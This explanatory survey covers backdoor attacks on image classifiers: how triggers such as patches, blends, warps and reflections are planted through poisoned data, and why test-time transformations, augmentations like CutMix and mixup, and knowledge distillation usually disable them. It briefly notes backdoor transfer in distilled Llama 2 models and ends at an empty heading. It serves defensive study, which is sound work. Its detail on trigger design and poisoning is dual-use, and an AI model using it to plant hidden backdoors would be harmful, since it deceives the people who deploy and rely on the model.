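# Why backdoor triggers fail under model distillation and image augmentation, and which trigger designs survive

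## Backdoors, distillation and augmentation in image classifiers

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign", "frog" or "7". A backdoor is a hidden association that makes the classifier return a label chosen by an attacker, called the target class, when a trigger is present. The trigger is a pattern or image property that the attacker picks in advance. Without the trigger, the model behaves as its owner expects, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor.

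Most triggers are fragile, and two routine steps in building a classifier often disable them, though neither is meant as a defence. Augmentation randomly alters training images so that the model learns to cope with variety, and knowledge distillation trains a small new model to imitate a large one. Researchers have designed triggers to survive one or both of these steps.

### A patch in the corner

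*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described the form of the attack that nearly all later work builds on. Its first experiments used MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The attacker adds digits with a bright pixel, or a small bright pattern, in the bottom right corner to the training set, gives them the label he wants, and trains the network on the mixture. That corner is always dark in the real digits, so no ordinary image carries the trigger by accident. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. The error rate on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without the attack. When digits had the bright pixel, the network failed to return the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time.

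A backdoor could be built from two networks side by side, one to classify the image and one to look for the trigger, with a switch at the end. An attacker who cannot change the architecture has to train a single network to do both, and the experiments show that this is possible. In a larger test on photographs of American road signs, Gu and colleagues used a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The backdoored network labelled 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. They also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They found groups of neurons in the network's last feature-extracting layer that fire only when a trigger is present.

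The attack needs few altered images. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, reproduced it on small colour photographs by altering only 75 of 50,000 images, using a black-and-white corner pattern of 3 × 3 pixels. Besides a patch, the trigger can also be a faint pattern blended over the whole picture, a reflection, a slight geometric warp, or a real object such as glasses (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*).

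### Two conditions, two measurements

Write f for the classifier, x for an image, y for its true label, c for the target class, and x ⊕ t for the image with the trigger applied. Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, a study of backdoors that pass from one model to another, define a backdoored classifier by two probabilities, which in this notation are:

Pr( f(x) = y ) ≥ 1 − ε

Pr( f(x ⊕ t) = c ) ≥ 1 − δ

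Here ε and δ are small numbers. The first line requires the model to be right on clean images, and the second requires it to return the target class on triggered ones. How small ε can be depends on the task, since untampered models also make mistakes. For example, Wang and Zhao's untampered teacher network classifies 90.6% of its clean test images correctly. They add that a model with no backdoor should rarely return c when the trigger appears. This condition separates a backdoor trigger from a universal adversarial perturbation, which is one fixed pattern that makes even an untampered model misclassify most images.

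Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test images that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate, as used from here on, is the share of triggered images from classes other than the target that the model assigns to the target class. Turner and colleagues also exclude images that already belong to the target class, but Abbasi and colleagues calculate the rate over all test images. With ten equally common classes, a trigger that has no effect would score about 10% under Abbasi and colleagues' definition and close to zero under Turner and colleagues'.

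Neither attack success rate nor clean accuracy means much alone. A broken model that classified every image as c would have a perfect attack success rate but a clean accuracy of 10%. When a second model learns from the first, both measures are needed for each model, because a high attack success rate on the first is no evidence about the second.

### What the attacker controls

*Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, distinguishes attackers who supply a dataset, attackers who run the training on a rented platform, and attackers who supply the finished model. The attacker has more power in each successive case, and the defender has less. The dataset and finished-model cases matter most for whether triggers survive.

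An attacker who poisons training data supplies only some of the images and their labels. The victim chooses the network, runs the training and augments the images as usual. The victim can also inspect the data, so it matters whether the labels match the images. In a poisoned-label attack, the attacker puts the trigger on images of other classes and relabels them as the target class. In a clean-label attack, the attacker puts the trigger only on images whose labels look correct to a human.

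Poisoned images with wrong labels are easy to spot. Turner and colleagues hid 100 of them in a training set of 50,000, then ranked the whole set by how badly a standard classifier trained on 1,024 clean images handled each image. They found about 20 of the 100 by looking at the 300 worst. Using correct labels avoids this problem but weakens the attack. If an image of a bird is labelled "bird", the network can learn the label from the bird without relying on the patch. When Turner and colleagues restricted the BadNets attack to correctly labelled images, it failed for nearly every target class, even when they poisoned a quarter of the class's images. To address this, they altered the poisoned images to make the objects in them harder to recognise.

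In Wang and Zhao's scenario, the attacker controls the teacher model's data, training and weights, then uploads the finished model to a public repository. A practitioner downloads it and uses it to train a smaller model. The attacker has almost no control over this step and does not know which small network, distillation method or settings the practitioner will choose. The attacker also lacks the practitioner's images, because Wang and Zhao split each training set into two halves with no image in common, one for each party. Earlier work often let both parties share a dataset, which makes the attack easier, so results from the two kinds of experiment are not directly comparable.

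The poisoner's trigger therefore has to survive the victim's augmentation before any model has learned it, while the publisher's trigger is already in a trained model but has to reach a new one through images that do not contain it.

### Knowledge distillation

Knowledge distillation trains a small student model to match the outputs or internal features of a larger teacher. The main reason for using it, according to Mansourian, Ahmadi and colleagues (2025) in *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation*, is that large networks need more memory and time than a phone or camera has available. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name and its usual form. They observe that the probabilities a classifier gives to wrong classes contain information. For a photograph of a BMW, a good network gives nearly all the probability to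 the right class, but it gives "garbage truck" many times more than "carrot", which reflects what the network has learned about how things look.

Such probabilities are often too close to zero to affect training, so Hinton and colleagues flatten the distribution. A network first computes a score zᵢ for each class i and then turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / τ)

Here τ is the temperature. Suppose three classes have scores of 10, 5 and 0. At τ = 1, their probabilities are 99.3%, 0.7% and less than 0.01%. At τ = 5, they are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, and the difference between the two unlikely classes is large enough for a student to learn from.

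The student then minimises a weighted sum of two losses. In the form that Wang and Zhao use, with lighter notation, it is:

L = (1 − α) · CE(true label, student) + α · τ² · KL(teacher ‖ student)

CE is cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is small when the student gives the true label a high probability. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's flattened probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they match. The distillation weight α sets how much the student's training relies on the teacher's outputs instead of the true labels. Raising the temperature shrinks the gradients of the second term roughly as 1/τ², so multiplying that term by τ² keeps the two terms in balance when the temperature changes. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the true labels than on the teacher's outputs.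 A student trained that way learns mostly from its teacher, even if the teacher is backdoored, and both α and τ affect how much of the backdoor it picks up.

What the student matches can also vary, and Gou, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Distillation*, sort the methods by it:

- Response-based distillation matches the teacher's final outputs, as in the formula above.
- Feature-based distillation matches the activations of the teacher's intermediate layers, after a transformation where the two networks' layers differ in shape.
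- Relation-based distillation matches relationships, for instance which images the teacher's features place close together.

Mansourian and colleagues call the same families logit-based, feature-based and similarity-based. They report that most of the best published results now come from feature-based methods. Wang and Zhao note that the plain response-based method remains a strong baseline and is widely used. A backdoor that survives only one family would still be a practical threat, but a much narrower one than the claim that it "survives distillation" suggests.

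A student model can learn to recognise a class that its training images never show. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the digits used to train a student. After they corrected a single bias term, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, apparently because the teacher's outputs on other digits had conveyed enough about what a 3 looks like. This suggests that a backdoor might also pass to a student trained only on clean images. However, a 3 shares strokes with a 2 and an 8, while a bright patch in a corner may share nothing with a clean photograph, so the experiment leaves the question open.

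Distillation also differs from fine-tuning, which continues training an existing network on a new task and keeps many of its old weights. Gu and colleagues retrained only the final layers of their backdoored American sign network on clean Swedish signs, and the trigger still cut its accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%. In a network without the backdoor, retrained the same way, the trigger lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points. A distilled student ordinarily receives none of the teacher's weights, so anything it inherits must come through the loss.

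Dataset distillation compresses a large dataset into a small synthetic one, as *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks on Dataset Distillation* (Chung, Chou and colleagues, 2023) explains. Despite the similar name, it is a different procedure from model distillation, and it has its own backdoor literature.

### Changing images during training and at test time

Augmentation means random changes to training images, such as crops, flips, noise or mixing two images. The network trains on a slightly different version of each image on every pass through the data, so it cannot rely on exact pixel positions. Turner and colleagues' classifier reached 92% clean accuracy with left-right flips and crops of two pixels, compared with 87% without augmentation. Because engineers use augmentation to improve accuracy, a data poisoner has to account for it even when the victim does not suspect an attack.

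A test-time transformation changes an image just before a trained model classifies it. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020) defines it as classifying T(x) instead of the original image x, where T might be a flip or a slight shrinking. The transformation does not change the model's weights or require clean data or knowledge of the trigger, so a user can apply it even to a model that runs on someone else's server.

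Flipping an image can affect a backdoor differently during training and at test time. When a victim flips poisoned images during training, the network sees both the original and the flipped trigger and can learn both. At test time the network is no longer learning, so the flipped trigger either still activates the backdoor or does not. An experiment that establishes resistance to flipping at one stage therefore does not establish it at the other.

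### The usual test beds

Most of the evidence comes from a few public datasets. The dataset sizes below are from the survey by Li and colleagues, which lists more backdoor papers under the CIFAR datasets than under any other.

| Dataset | Content | Image size in pixels | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles, 10 classes | 32 × 32 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
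| GTSRB | German traffic signs, 43 classes | Varies | 34,799 | 12,630 |
| ImageNet | Everyday objects and animals, 1,000 classes | 224 × 224 | 1,281,167 | 50,000 |

Backdoor researchers often use a subset of ImageNet to save computation; Wang and Zhao, for example, use 50 randomly chosen classes. The networks in these studies are also small compared with large current models, which have billions of adjustable weights. One of Wang and Zhao's teachers is ResNet-34, which has about 21 million weights in its standard form, and one of their students is MobileNet-V2, which has 2 to 3.5 million, depending on the number of classes.

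Image size affects whether a trigger survives. A 3 × 3 pixel patch covers nearly 1% of a CIFAR-10 image but only about 0.02% of an ImageNet image. A two-pixel shift from cropping is 6% of the width of a CIFAR-10 image but less than 1% of the width of an ImageNet image. The same patch and crop are therefore quite different tests on the two datasets, and a success rate measured on one cannot be assumed to hold on the other.

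## How changing the image breaks the trigger

Flipping or shifting an image at test time can defeat a backdoor by changing the trigger so that it no longer matches what the network learned, but the backdoor remains in the weights. Augmentation during training can weaken the link between the trigger and the target class, so the network learns a weaker backdoor or none.

### A trigger in the wrong place

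In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li and colleagues measured how closely a trigger has to match the original. They trained VGG-19 and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, with poisoned images making up a quarter of the training set. The trigger was a 3 × 3 square of black and grey pixels in the bottom right corner. They then moved the square on the test images. The attack success rate was 100% with the square in its original place, but fell below 50% when the square moved two or three pixels, which is less than 10% of the image's width.

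Li and colleagues also varied the colour of the trigger's grey pixels, which had a value of 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. Darkening them made the attack success rate fall sharply, while brightening them had no effect. Perhaps the network had learned to respond to any sufficiently strong contrast in that corner of the image, but the researchers left the question open.

The experiment probably makes the trigger look more fragile than it would be in a real attack. Li and colleagues randomly cropped the training images before adding the square, so the trigger always appeared in the same position during training. In a real attack, the poisoner adds the trigger before the victim crops the images, so cropping shifts the trigger along with the rest of the picture.

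A user can turn this sensitivity into a defence with a test-time transformation T. The number to bring down is the attack success rate after the change:

R(T) = Pr( f(T(x ⊕ t)) = c, given y ≠ c )

The user also needs f(T(x)) to stay correct on clean images. Li and colleagues tested a left-right flip and a method they call ShrinkPad, which shrinks the image by a few pixels and places it at a random position inside a black border. They compared these with changes that leave the trigger in place. The results below are for ResNet-34. The blended attack uses a faint version of a 3 × 3 square, and the label-consistent attack is the clean-label method of Turner and colleagues. Clean accuracy is measured on the network with the plain patch backdoor.

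| Test-time transformation | Clean accuracy | Attack success: patch | Attack success: blended | Attack success: label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 100% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Flip | 93.6% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.8% |
| ShrinkPad, 4 pixels | 91.4% | 1.5% | 1.8% | 4.8% |
| Strongest noise tested | 36.4% | 100% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| Strongest brightness change tested | 93.4% | 100% | 98.4% | 92.6% |

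Flipping the image barely reduces accuracy and stops two of the attacks. It has no effect on the label-consistent attack, whose trigger is symmetrical and so looks the same when flipped. Shrinking the image by two pixels instead of four was less effective, and the patch still succeeded 14.9% of the time.

Noise harmed the classifier more than the backdoor. At the strongest noise level, the network misclassified nearly two thirds of clean images, but the patch still triggered the backdoor every time, presumably because a black-and-white square stands out more than the outline of an object such as a deer. Li and colleagues therefore recommend transformations that shift the image's contents.

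They also computed saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence the output. In ordinary triggered images, these pixels were centred on the trigger. After shrinking, the most influential pixels lay mostly on the object. The channels that contributed most to the prediction were also nearly the same for shrunken triggered images as for clean ones. This fits the explanation that the transformation leaves the backdoor in place but stops the trigger from activating it.

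### Fainter triggers

*INK* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2023) tested four attacks that are harder to see than a patch. WaNet warps the image slightly, and LIRA adds a faint pattern found by optimisation. Sleeper Agent and Narcissus are clean-label attacks that also rely on optimisation. Each cell gives the attack success rate on CIFAR-10, then on GTSRB.

| Change to the image | WaNet | LIRA | Sleeper Agent | Narcissus |
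|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% / 95.9% | 95.2% / 98.7% | 78.6% / 90.3% | 99.0% / 99.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 58.9% / 3.0% | 13.5% / 85.4% | 52.3% / 79.7% | 93.8% / 85.8% |
| Optical distortion | 62.4% / 61.6% | 98.7% / 99.3% | 46.9% / 67.6% | 94.3% / 87.4% |
| Affine change (such as rotation or shear) | 39.5% / 71.0% | 96.1% / 93.3% | 77.5% / 85.5% | 90.2% / 73.8% |
| Shrinking with padding | 51.9% / 47.8% | 96.1% / 99.6% | 45.2% / 55.8% | 94.5% / 87.9% |
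| Median filter and shrinking | 39.9% / 19.9% | 98.4% / 85.7% | 37.5% / 46.3% | 95.2% / 76.7% |

WaNet weakened under every change, as expected of a trigger made of small displacements. LIRA withstood all the geometric changes on CIFAR-10 but failed under noise, which had no effect on Li and colleagues' patch. On GTSRB, the same noise barely weakened LIRA but disabled WaNet. A transformation that works against one trigger on one dataset may therefore fail against another trigger or on another dataset.

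Liu and colleagues do not state whether they applied these changes during training or at test time, but test time is more likely. They attribute the resilience of LIRA and Narcissus to augmentations that those attacks already include in training, and add that changes absent from training can still do serious damage. This explanation makes sense only if the tested changes came after training. They also do not report clean accuracy for these runs, so it is unclear whether the classifier remained usable. They ran the tests to compare the four attacks with their own trigger, image variance, which kept most of its effect.

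Pal, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning*, measured how much clean accuracy is lost when image changes weaken a trigger. They trained VGG-16 networks on a fifth of CIFAR-10 under three attacks with a 5 × 5 corner patch. They then altered test images that all carried the trigger, using changes such as noise, blur, rotation, flips, crops, greyscale, colour changes and blacked-out squares. No single change worked reliably. Cropping out half the image, enlarging the rest and turning it upside down reduced attack success considerably, but clean accuracy fell to about 20%, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes.

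### Later tests of test-time transformations

ShrinkPad did worse in newer experiments than in the original ones. *REFINE* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested it against seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and on 50 classes of ImageNet. On each dataset, four of the seven attacks kept a success rate above 10%. WaNet still succeeded 34.8% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 40.1% on ImageNet. Even the plain patch still succeeded 13.4% of the time on CIFAR-10, while clean accuracy dropped from 91.2% to 84.5%.

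ShrinkPad did even worse in *Lite-BD* (Miah and Bi, 2026). Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, it left an average attack success rate of 39.0% and lowered clean accuracy from 93.3% to 69.6%. On GTSRB, it reduced average attack success to 17.3%, but clean accuracy was 8.2%, so the classifier was mostly unusable. The patch attack in *Lite-BD* still succeeded 49.5% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.5% in Li and colleagues' experiment. The *Lite-BD* patch was 6 × 6 pixels, four times the area of Li and colleagues' patch, which may explain part of the gap. Random cropping after poisoning could also make a trigger more tolerant of shifts, but these experiments do not separate the effect of cropping from that of patch size.

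Chen and colleagues argue that a trade-off is unavoidable as long as the classifier and its labels stay fixed. They prove a bound on how much a transformation can change the network's output on average:

average change in output ≤ 2α√K · W

K is the number of classes, W is the distance between the distributions of the network's internal features before and after the transformation, and α is a factor that depends on the data. If the transformation barely changes the features, the output cannot change much, even on a triggered image. A stronger transformation can change the output on triggered images, but it also changes the features of clean images, because the user does not know which features belong to the trigger. In tests of ShrinkPad against the patch attack, a wider border lowered both attack success and clean accuracy.

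Repairing the image after damaging it eases the trade-off between blocking the trigger and preserving clean accuracy. Miah and Bi compared ten pairs of a transformation and its approximate inverse, using 100 images and five attacks. Halving the image's size and enlarging it again reduced attack success the most. Their full defence uses a pretrained network to enlarge the image. The network has learned how natural pictures look, which helps it restore the object but not the trigger. A second stage filters out suspicious spatial frequencies. With both stages, the average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 7.2% and clean accuracy was 88.2%. The newest comparison, *Beyond Small Patches* (2026), reports an attack success rate of 3.8% and clean accuracy of 85.8% for its own purification method, TRIM, on a different set of attacks.

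ShrinkPad's remaining advantage is speed. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) reports that it takes roughly 3 to 5 milliseconds per image, but that its success varies widely between attacks and datasets. The fragility of triggers can also be used to detect them. Abbasi and colleagues describe detectors that classify several altered copies of an image and flag the image if the predictions are unstable. These detectors do not need to recover the correct label.

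### Mixing images during training

Ordinary augmentation during training does not remove a patch backdoor. Pal and colleagues trained their networks with random crops, left-right flips and slight rotations, and the patch attacks still succeeded 100% of the time.

Augmenting the training images can even help the attacker. Li and colleagues trained networks on images that they had randomly flipped and shrunk after adding the trigger. They meant this to strengthen the attack, but in this experiment they also altered the clean images in the same way, as a victim would when augmenting a poisoned dataset. The patch then succeeded 100% of the time under both flipping and four-pixel ShrinkPad. Attack success fell steeply only when the defender shrank the test images more than the training images had been shrunk.

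CutMix has a different effect because it also changes the labels. It cuts a rectangle out of one training image, pastes it onto another, and mixes the two labels in proportion to the areas. Suppose the target class is "deer" and the trigger is a 3 × 3 patch, which covers 9 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. If CutMix copies a 12 × 12 corner of a poisoned deer image, trigger included, onto a picture of a frog, the rectangle covers 14% of the image, so the new label is 14% deer and 86% frog. The network then trains on the complete trigger with a mostly frog label. If a piece of the frog picture covers the trigger instead, the label is 86% deer with no trigger present, so the network has to learn what deer look like to predict both labels correctly.

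Mixup averages two whole images, pixel by pixel, and mixes their labels in the same proportion:

x̂ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

ŷ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1. If x₁ carries the trigger, the trigger fades to a fraction λ of its strength, and the target class's share of the label also falls to λ. So when every image of the target class carries the trigger, the trigger's strength still predicts the label very well.

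A rough calculation shows that under CutMix the trigger still predicts the target class, but less reliably. Let s be the share of the mixed image that comes from a triggered target-class image, with the rest from another class. Assume that all values of s are equally likely and that the trigger is tiny and randomly placed, so that it survives with probability s. Among mixed images that contain the trigger, the target class's average share of the label is E[s²] / E[s] = 2/3. Among those without it, the average share is E[s(1 − s)] / E[1 − s] = 1/3.

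In *DP-InstaHide*, Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021) put random 4 × 4 patches on CIFAR-10 images of a target class, at random positions and without changing the labels, and trained a ResNet-18 on the result. They then patched test images from one other class and counted how many the network assigned to the target class. The figures are averages over 20 runs with different pairs of classes.

| Training | Clean accuracy, 10% of target class patched | Attack success, 10% patched | Clean accuracy, all patched | Attack success, all patched |
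|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 94.3% | 45.6% | 85.0% | 98.3% |
| Mixup | 94.4% | 23.9% | 85.3% | 99.8% |
| CutMix | 95.1% | 7.0% | 94.2% | 14.1% |

The clean accuracies support the explanation. When the whole class carried the patch, networks trained without mixing or with mixup scored about 85% on clean images. A network that normally scores 94.3% would score about that if it failed on every clean image of one class out of ten, so these networks had apparently learned the patch in place of the class. With CutMix, clean accuracy returned to 94.2%. When only a tenth of the class carried the patch, the network still had to learn the real object to classify the other nine tenths, and mixup helped too.

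Patching a whole class is an extreme case, since an attacker rarely controls every image in it. The exact figures also differ between versions of the work. An earlier version, *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020), averaged only four runs. When the whole class carried the patch, it found an attack success rate of 36% with CutMix and 100% with mixup. CutMix still did better than mixup, but it looks much less effective than in the later paper. Against the label-consistent attack, the later paper found that CutMix lowered attack success from 65% to 15%, and mixup lowered it to 25%.

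### When augmentation fails

CutMix depends on separating the trigger from the rest of the picture, which is impossible when the trigger covers the whole picture. *Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification* (2024) describes a defence that briefly retrains a backdoored network on images altered with mixup. Replacing mixup with CutMix made the defence much worse at removing a trigger blended into the image. RandAugment, which applies random combinations of standard changes, did comparatively well but greatly reduced accuracy on clean images. Mixup therefore beat CutMix here, the opposite of their ranking for small patches, although this defence starts from a finished model and Borgnia and colleagues trained from scratch.

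Whole-image patterns also resist shrinking. When Miah and Bi used only the resizing stage of their defence, the patch attack's success rate fell to 4.0%, but it stayed at 95.3% for a trigger made of stripes across the picture and 94.4% for one made of a smooth, slowly varying pattern. Both patterns survive the loss of fine detail, and weakening them required the frequency filter.

Some triggers are themselves image transformations. The BATT attack uses rotation as its trigger. Shrinking a rotated image leaves it rotated, and Chen and colleagues found that ShrinkPad left the attack's success rate at 100% on both datasets. Real objects can also be triggers. If the trigger is a green car, no flip or crop can remove it without removing the car. *DeepSweep* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) excludes such triggers from the scope of its augmentation defence.

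An attacker who expects a particular augmentation can also prepare for it. Borgnia and colleagues tested this only on a kind of poisoning that uses no trigger and makes a network misclassify one chosen image. Mixing four images at a time reduced that attack's success rate to 5%, but the attack succeeded 55% of the time when the attacker planned for the mixing. The 14.1% for CutMix therefore applies to a backdoor attacker who did not know about the defence.

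### Changing the images and the model

Several defences combine altered images with further training. Qiu and colleagues screened 71 augmentation functions and kept six. They used some to retrain a backdoored network on clean images, which changed the association it had learned, and others to alter each image at test time, which changed the trigger. This combination worked against eight attacks and did better than ShrinkPad alone.

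Mixing can also spread a trigger over many classes. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025) applies mixup in semi-supervised learning, where many training images have no labels. In one example, the trigger became more closely associated with "horse" than with the target class, "bird". The main protection came from two other measures, which had already cut attack success from 90% to 1%. Mixup was added to recover some of the clean accuracy lost through those measures.

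For self-training, Pal and colleagues used the severe crop and upside-down flip that had ruined clean accuracy at test time. In self-training, a teacher network trained on labelled images labels further images, and a student network trains on those labels. Pal and colleagues discarded the original labels, some of which the attacker had chosen, and had the backdoored teacher relabel cropped and flipped versions of the old images. These changes made the teacher less likely to respond to the trigger. The teacher also labelled a larger set of new, unaltered images.

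When 1% of the new images carried the trigger, attack success fell from 100% to 2.4% for a grey patch and 5.0% for a coloured one. Clean accuracy dropped by eight to ten percentage points. When 10% of the new images carried the trigger, attack success was still 75.0% for the grey patch and 50.9% for the coloured one. The teacher assigned the target class to many of those images, and the student learned from them to associate the trigger with that class.

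In a preliminary experiment, Pal and colleagues used no severe augmentation and trained the student only on clean new images labelled by the backdoored teacher. The student's attack success rate was 0.81%, and its clean accuracy was 80.1%, compared with 81.5% for the teacher. When they added the old, partly poisoned images, also labelled by the teacher, the attack success rate returned to 99.98%.

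## Why a distilled student usually does not learn the backdoor

A distilled student usually does not learn the backdoor because it learns from the teacher's outputs on clean images, and an ordinary backdoor hardly affects those outputs. Pal and colleagues trained a student network on clean images that a backdoored teacher had labelled, and the trigger worked on the student less than 1% of the time. Ordinary knowledge distillation, in which the student matches the teacher's probabilities, usually has the same result, even when the backdoor works almost every time in the teacher and nobody has tried to remove it.

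### One clean image through distillation

Take a teacher that labels any road sign with a yellow square on it as a speed-limit sign. A practitioner shows this teacher a clean photograph of a stop sign. The teacher gives "stop" nearly all the probability and divides the rest among the other signs. The student processes the same photograph and produces probabilities of its own. Write pᵢ for the teacher's flattened probability for class i and qᵢ for the student's. The gradient that Hinton and colleagues derive, multiplied by the usual factor τ², is:

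τ (qᵢ − pᵢ)

This expression gives the distillation term's effect on the student's score for class i. The term lowers the score if the student gives the class more probability than the teacher does, and raises it if the student gives less. The other term of the loss trains the student to predict the true label, "stop". The practitioner repeats this with thousands of photographs, none of which shows a yellow square, so the teacher's response to the square never enters the loss.

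If two teachers give identical outputs on every photograph used for distillation, their students will be identical even if only one teacher has a backdoor, provided the students start from the same weights and see the photographs in the same order. A backdoor therefore cannot pass to the student unless it changes the teacher's outputs on those photographs. In feature-based distillation, it would have to change the teacher's internal activations on them.

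Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this problem support mismatch in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*. The support of a dataset is, roughly, the range of inputs it can contain. Attackers create triggered images by altering them artificially, so these images have almost no chance of appearing in clean distillation data. In *Taught Well Learned Ill*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) give the same explanation for why most backdoors fail under distillation. Watermarks, which are secret responses that help owners prove a model is theirs, have a similar weakness. According to *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (2020), the inputs that reveal an ordinary watermark differ from the model's normal inputs. Someone who copies the model using only normal inputs can therefore lose the watermark.

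### What small probabilities could carry

The argument about the two teachers applies only if the backdoor leaves no trace in the teacher's outputs on clean images, and those outputs can carry a lot of information. Hinton and colleagues trained a student that recognised the digit 3 without having seen one. When they trained another student only on 7s and 8s and then lowered its bias towards those two classes, it misclassified just 13.2% of a test set containing all ten digits.

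Students can also learn a teacher's tolerance for altered images. Hinton and colleagues trained a large network on digits shifted by up to two pixels, and it made 67 test errors. A smaller network trained on unshifted digits without a teacher made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's outputs, still using unshifted digits, it made only 74.

Temperature determines how much of this information reaches the student. Suppose a teacher gives three classes scores of 8, 1 and 0 on a clean image, and the third is the attacker's target class. A backdoor that slightly affects clean images would raise the third score, for example to 1.

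| Teacher's scores | Probabilities at temperature 1 | Probabilities at temperature 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 0 | 0.999, 0.0009, 0.0003 | 0.69, 0.17, 0.14 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 0.998, 0.0009, 0.0009 | 0.67, 0.17, 0.17 |

The backdoor changes the target class's probability by about 0.0006 at temperature 1 and about 0.026 at temperature 5. For a student that already matches the first row, the resulting pull on the target score is about 0.0006 at temperature 1 and 0.13 at temperature 5, roughly 220 times as strong.

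Raising the target score equally on every image would teach the student only a slight preference for the target class. To pass on a response to the trigger, the shift has to vary with something in the image that the trigger also contains or exaggerates. In a simplified form, the teacher's score for target class c on image x is:

v(x) = u(x) + b · g(x)

Here u is the ordinary evidence for class c, g measures how strongly the image activates the part of the network that detects the trigger, and b is the effect of that detection on the score. With an ordinary backdoor, g is close to zero on all clean images, so the student has nothing to copy. If g is small but varies across clean images, the student can learn to reproduce that variation and may then respond strongly to a triggered image, where g is large.

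### The older attacks after distillation

Liu and colleagues distilled teachers carrying the four attacks they had also tested against image changes: WaNet, LIRA, Sleeper Agent and Narcissus. The attacker could poison the teacher's training data but not the student's. In the standard setting, teacher and student had the same architecture and used the same dataset. In the other settings, they changed the student's architecture to GoogLeNet, or distilled on CINIC-10 (a larger dataset with the same ten classes and some images from ImageNet) or on a related dataset they call CIFAR-9. The table gives attack success rates for teachers trained on CIFAR-10.

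| Attack | Teacher | Student, standard | Student, different architecture | Student, CINIC-10 | Student, CIFAR-9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 98.6% | 2.9% | 1.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| LIRA | 95.2% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| Sleeper Agent | 78.6% | 1.7% | 2.9% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Narcissus | 99.0% | 2.1% | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.6% |

On the GTSRB road sign dataset, no student exceeded 2.6%. Ordinary mistakes would produce about the same rates. Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 teachers classified about 86% of clean images correctly. A ten-class network with that accuracy, if its mistakes were spread evenly, would assign 1.6% of the images from other classes to the target class. The 16 student results in the table average 1.7%, so ordinary mistakes could account for nearly all of that rate. However, Liu and colleagues don't give the temperature or distillation weight in their description of the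 four settings, and both can matter.

Lee and colleagues do give these settings, and they used larger images. They distilled backdoored ImageNet classifiers at a temperature of 4 and a distillation weight of 0.7, which makes the student rely mainly on its teacher. They tested two pairs of networks and four attacks: a patch, a blended pattern, WaNet, and Refool, which adds a reflection. Every attack succeeded more than 96% of the time in the teachers. In the students, the patch and the blended pattern succeeded at most 0.12% of the time, WaNet at most 0.58%, and Refool at most 0.98%. Each ImageNet class makes up 0.1% of the test images, so a trigger with no effect would succeed about 0.1% of the time or less. Refool's rate is several times higher but still far too low to be useful to an attacker. The students also lost almost no clean accuracy. Students of the backdoored ResNet-50 teachers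 scored between 70.4% and 71.0%, compared with 70.5% for a student of an untampered teacher.

*Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reported less uniform results. The study used 10,000 clean images to distill ten CIFAR-10 teachers, each with a different backdoor. Every backdoor succeeded at least 94% of the time in its teacher. Seven of the ten students had attack success rates below 5%, but the other three reached 9.1%, 11.1% and 17.8%. These students classified only 69% to 79% of clean images correctly, so ordinary mistakes would account for two or three percentage points of the attack success rate. The highest rate came from an 8 × 8 pixel patch, which covers 6% of a CIFAR-10 image and may hide part of the object. Applying the same patch to a student of an untampered teacher would show how much of that rate the patch causes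 without a backdoor.

Early results for language models are similar. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) distilled teachers with six existing backdoors, each into a clean Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, using an ordinary set of instructions. The backdoors succeeded about 20% of the time in the teachers and less than 6% of the time in the students. For images, distillation removes backdoors reliably enough that *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022) uses it as a defense.

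### Why the backdoor stays inactive on clean images

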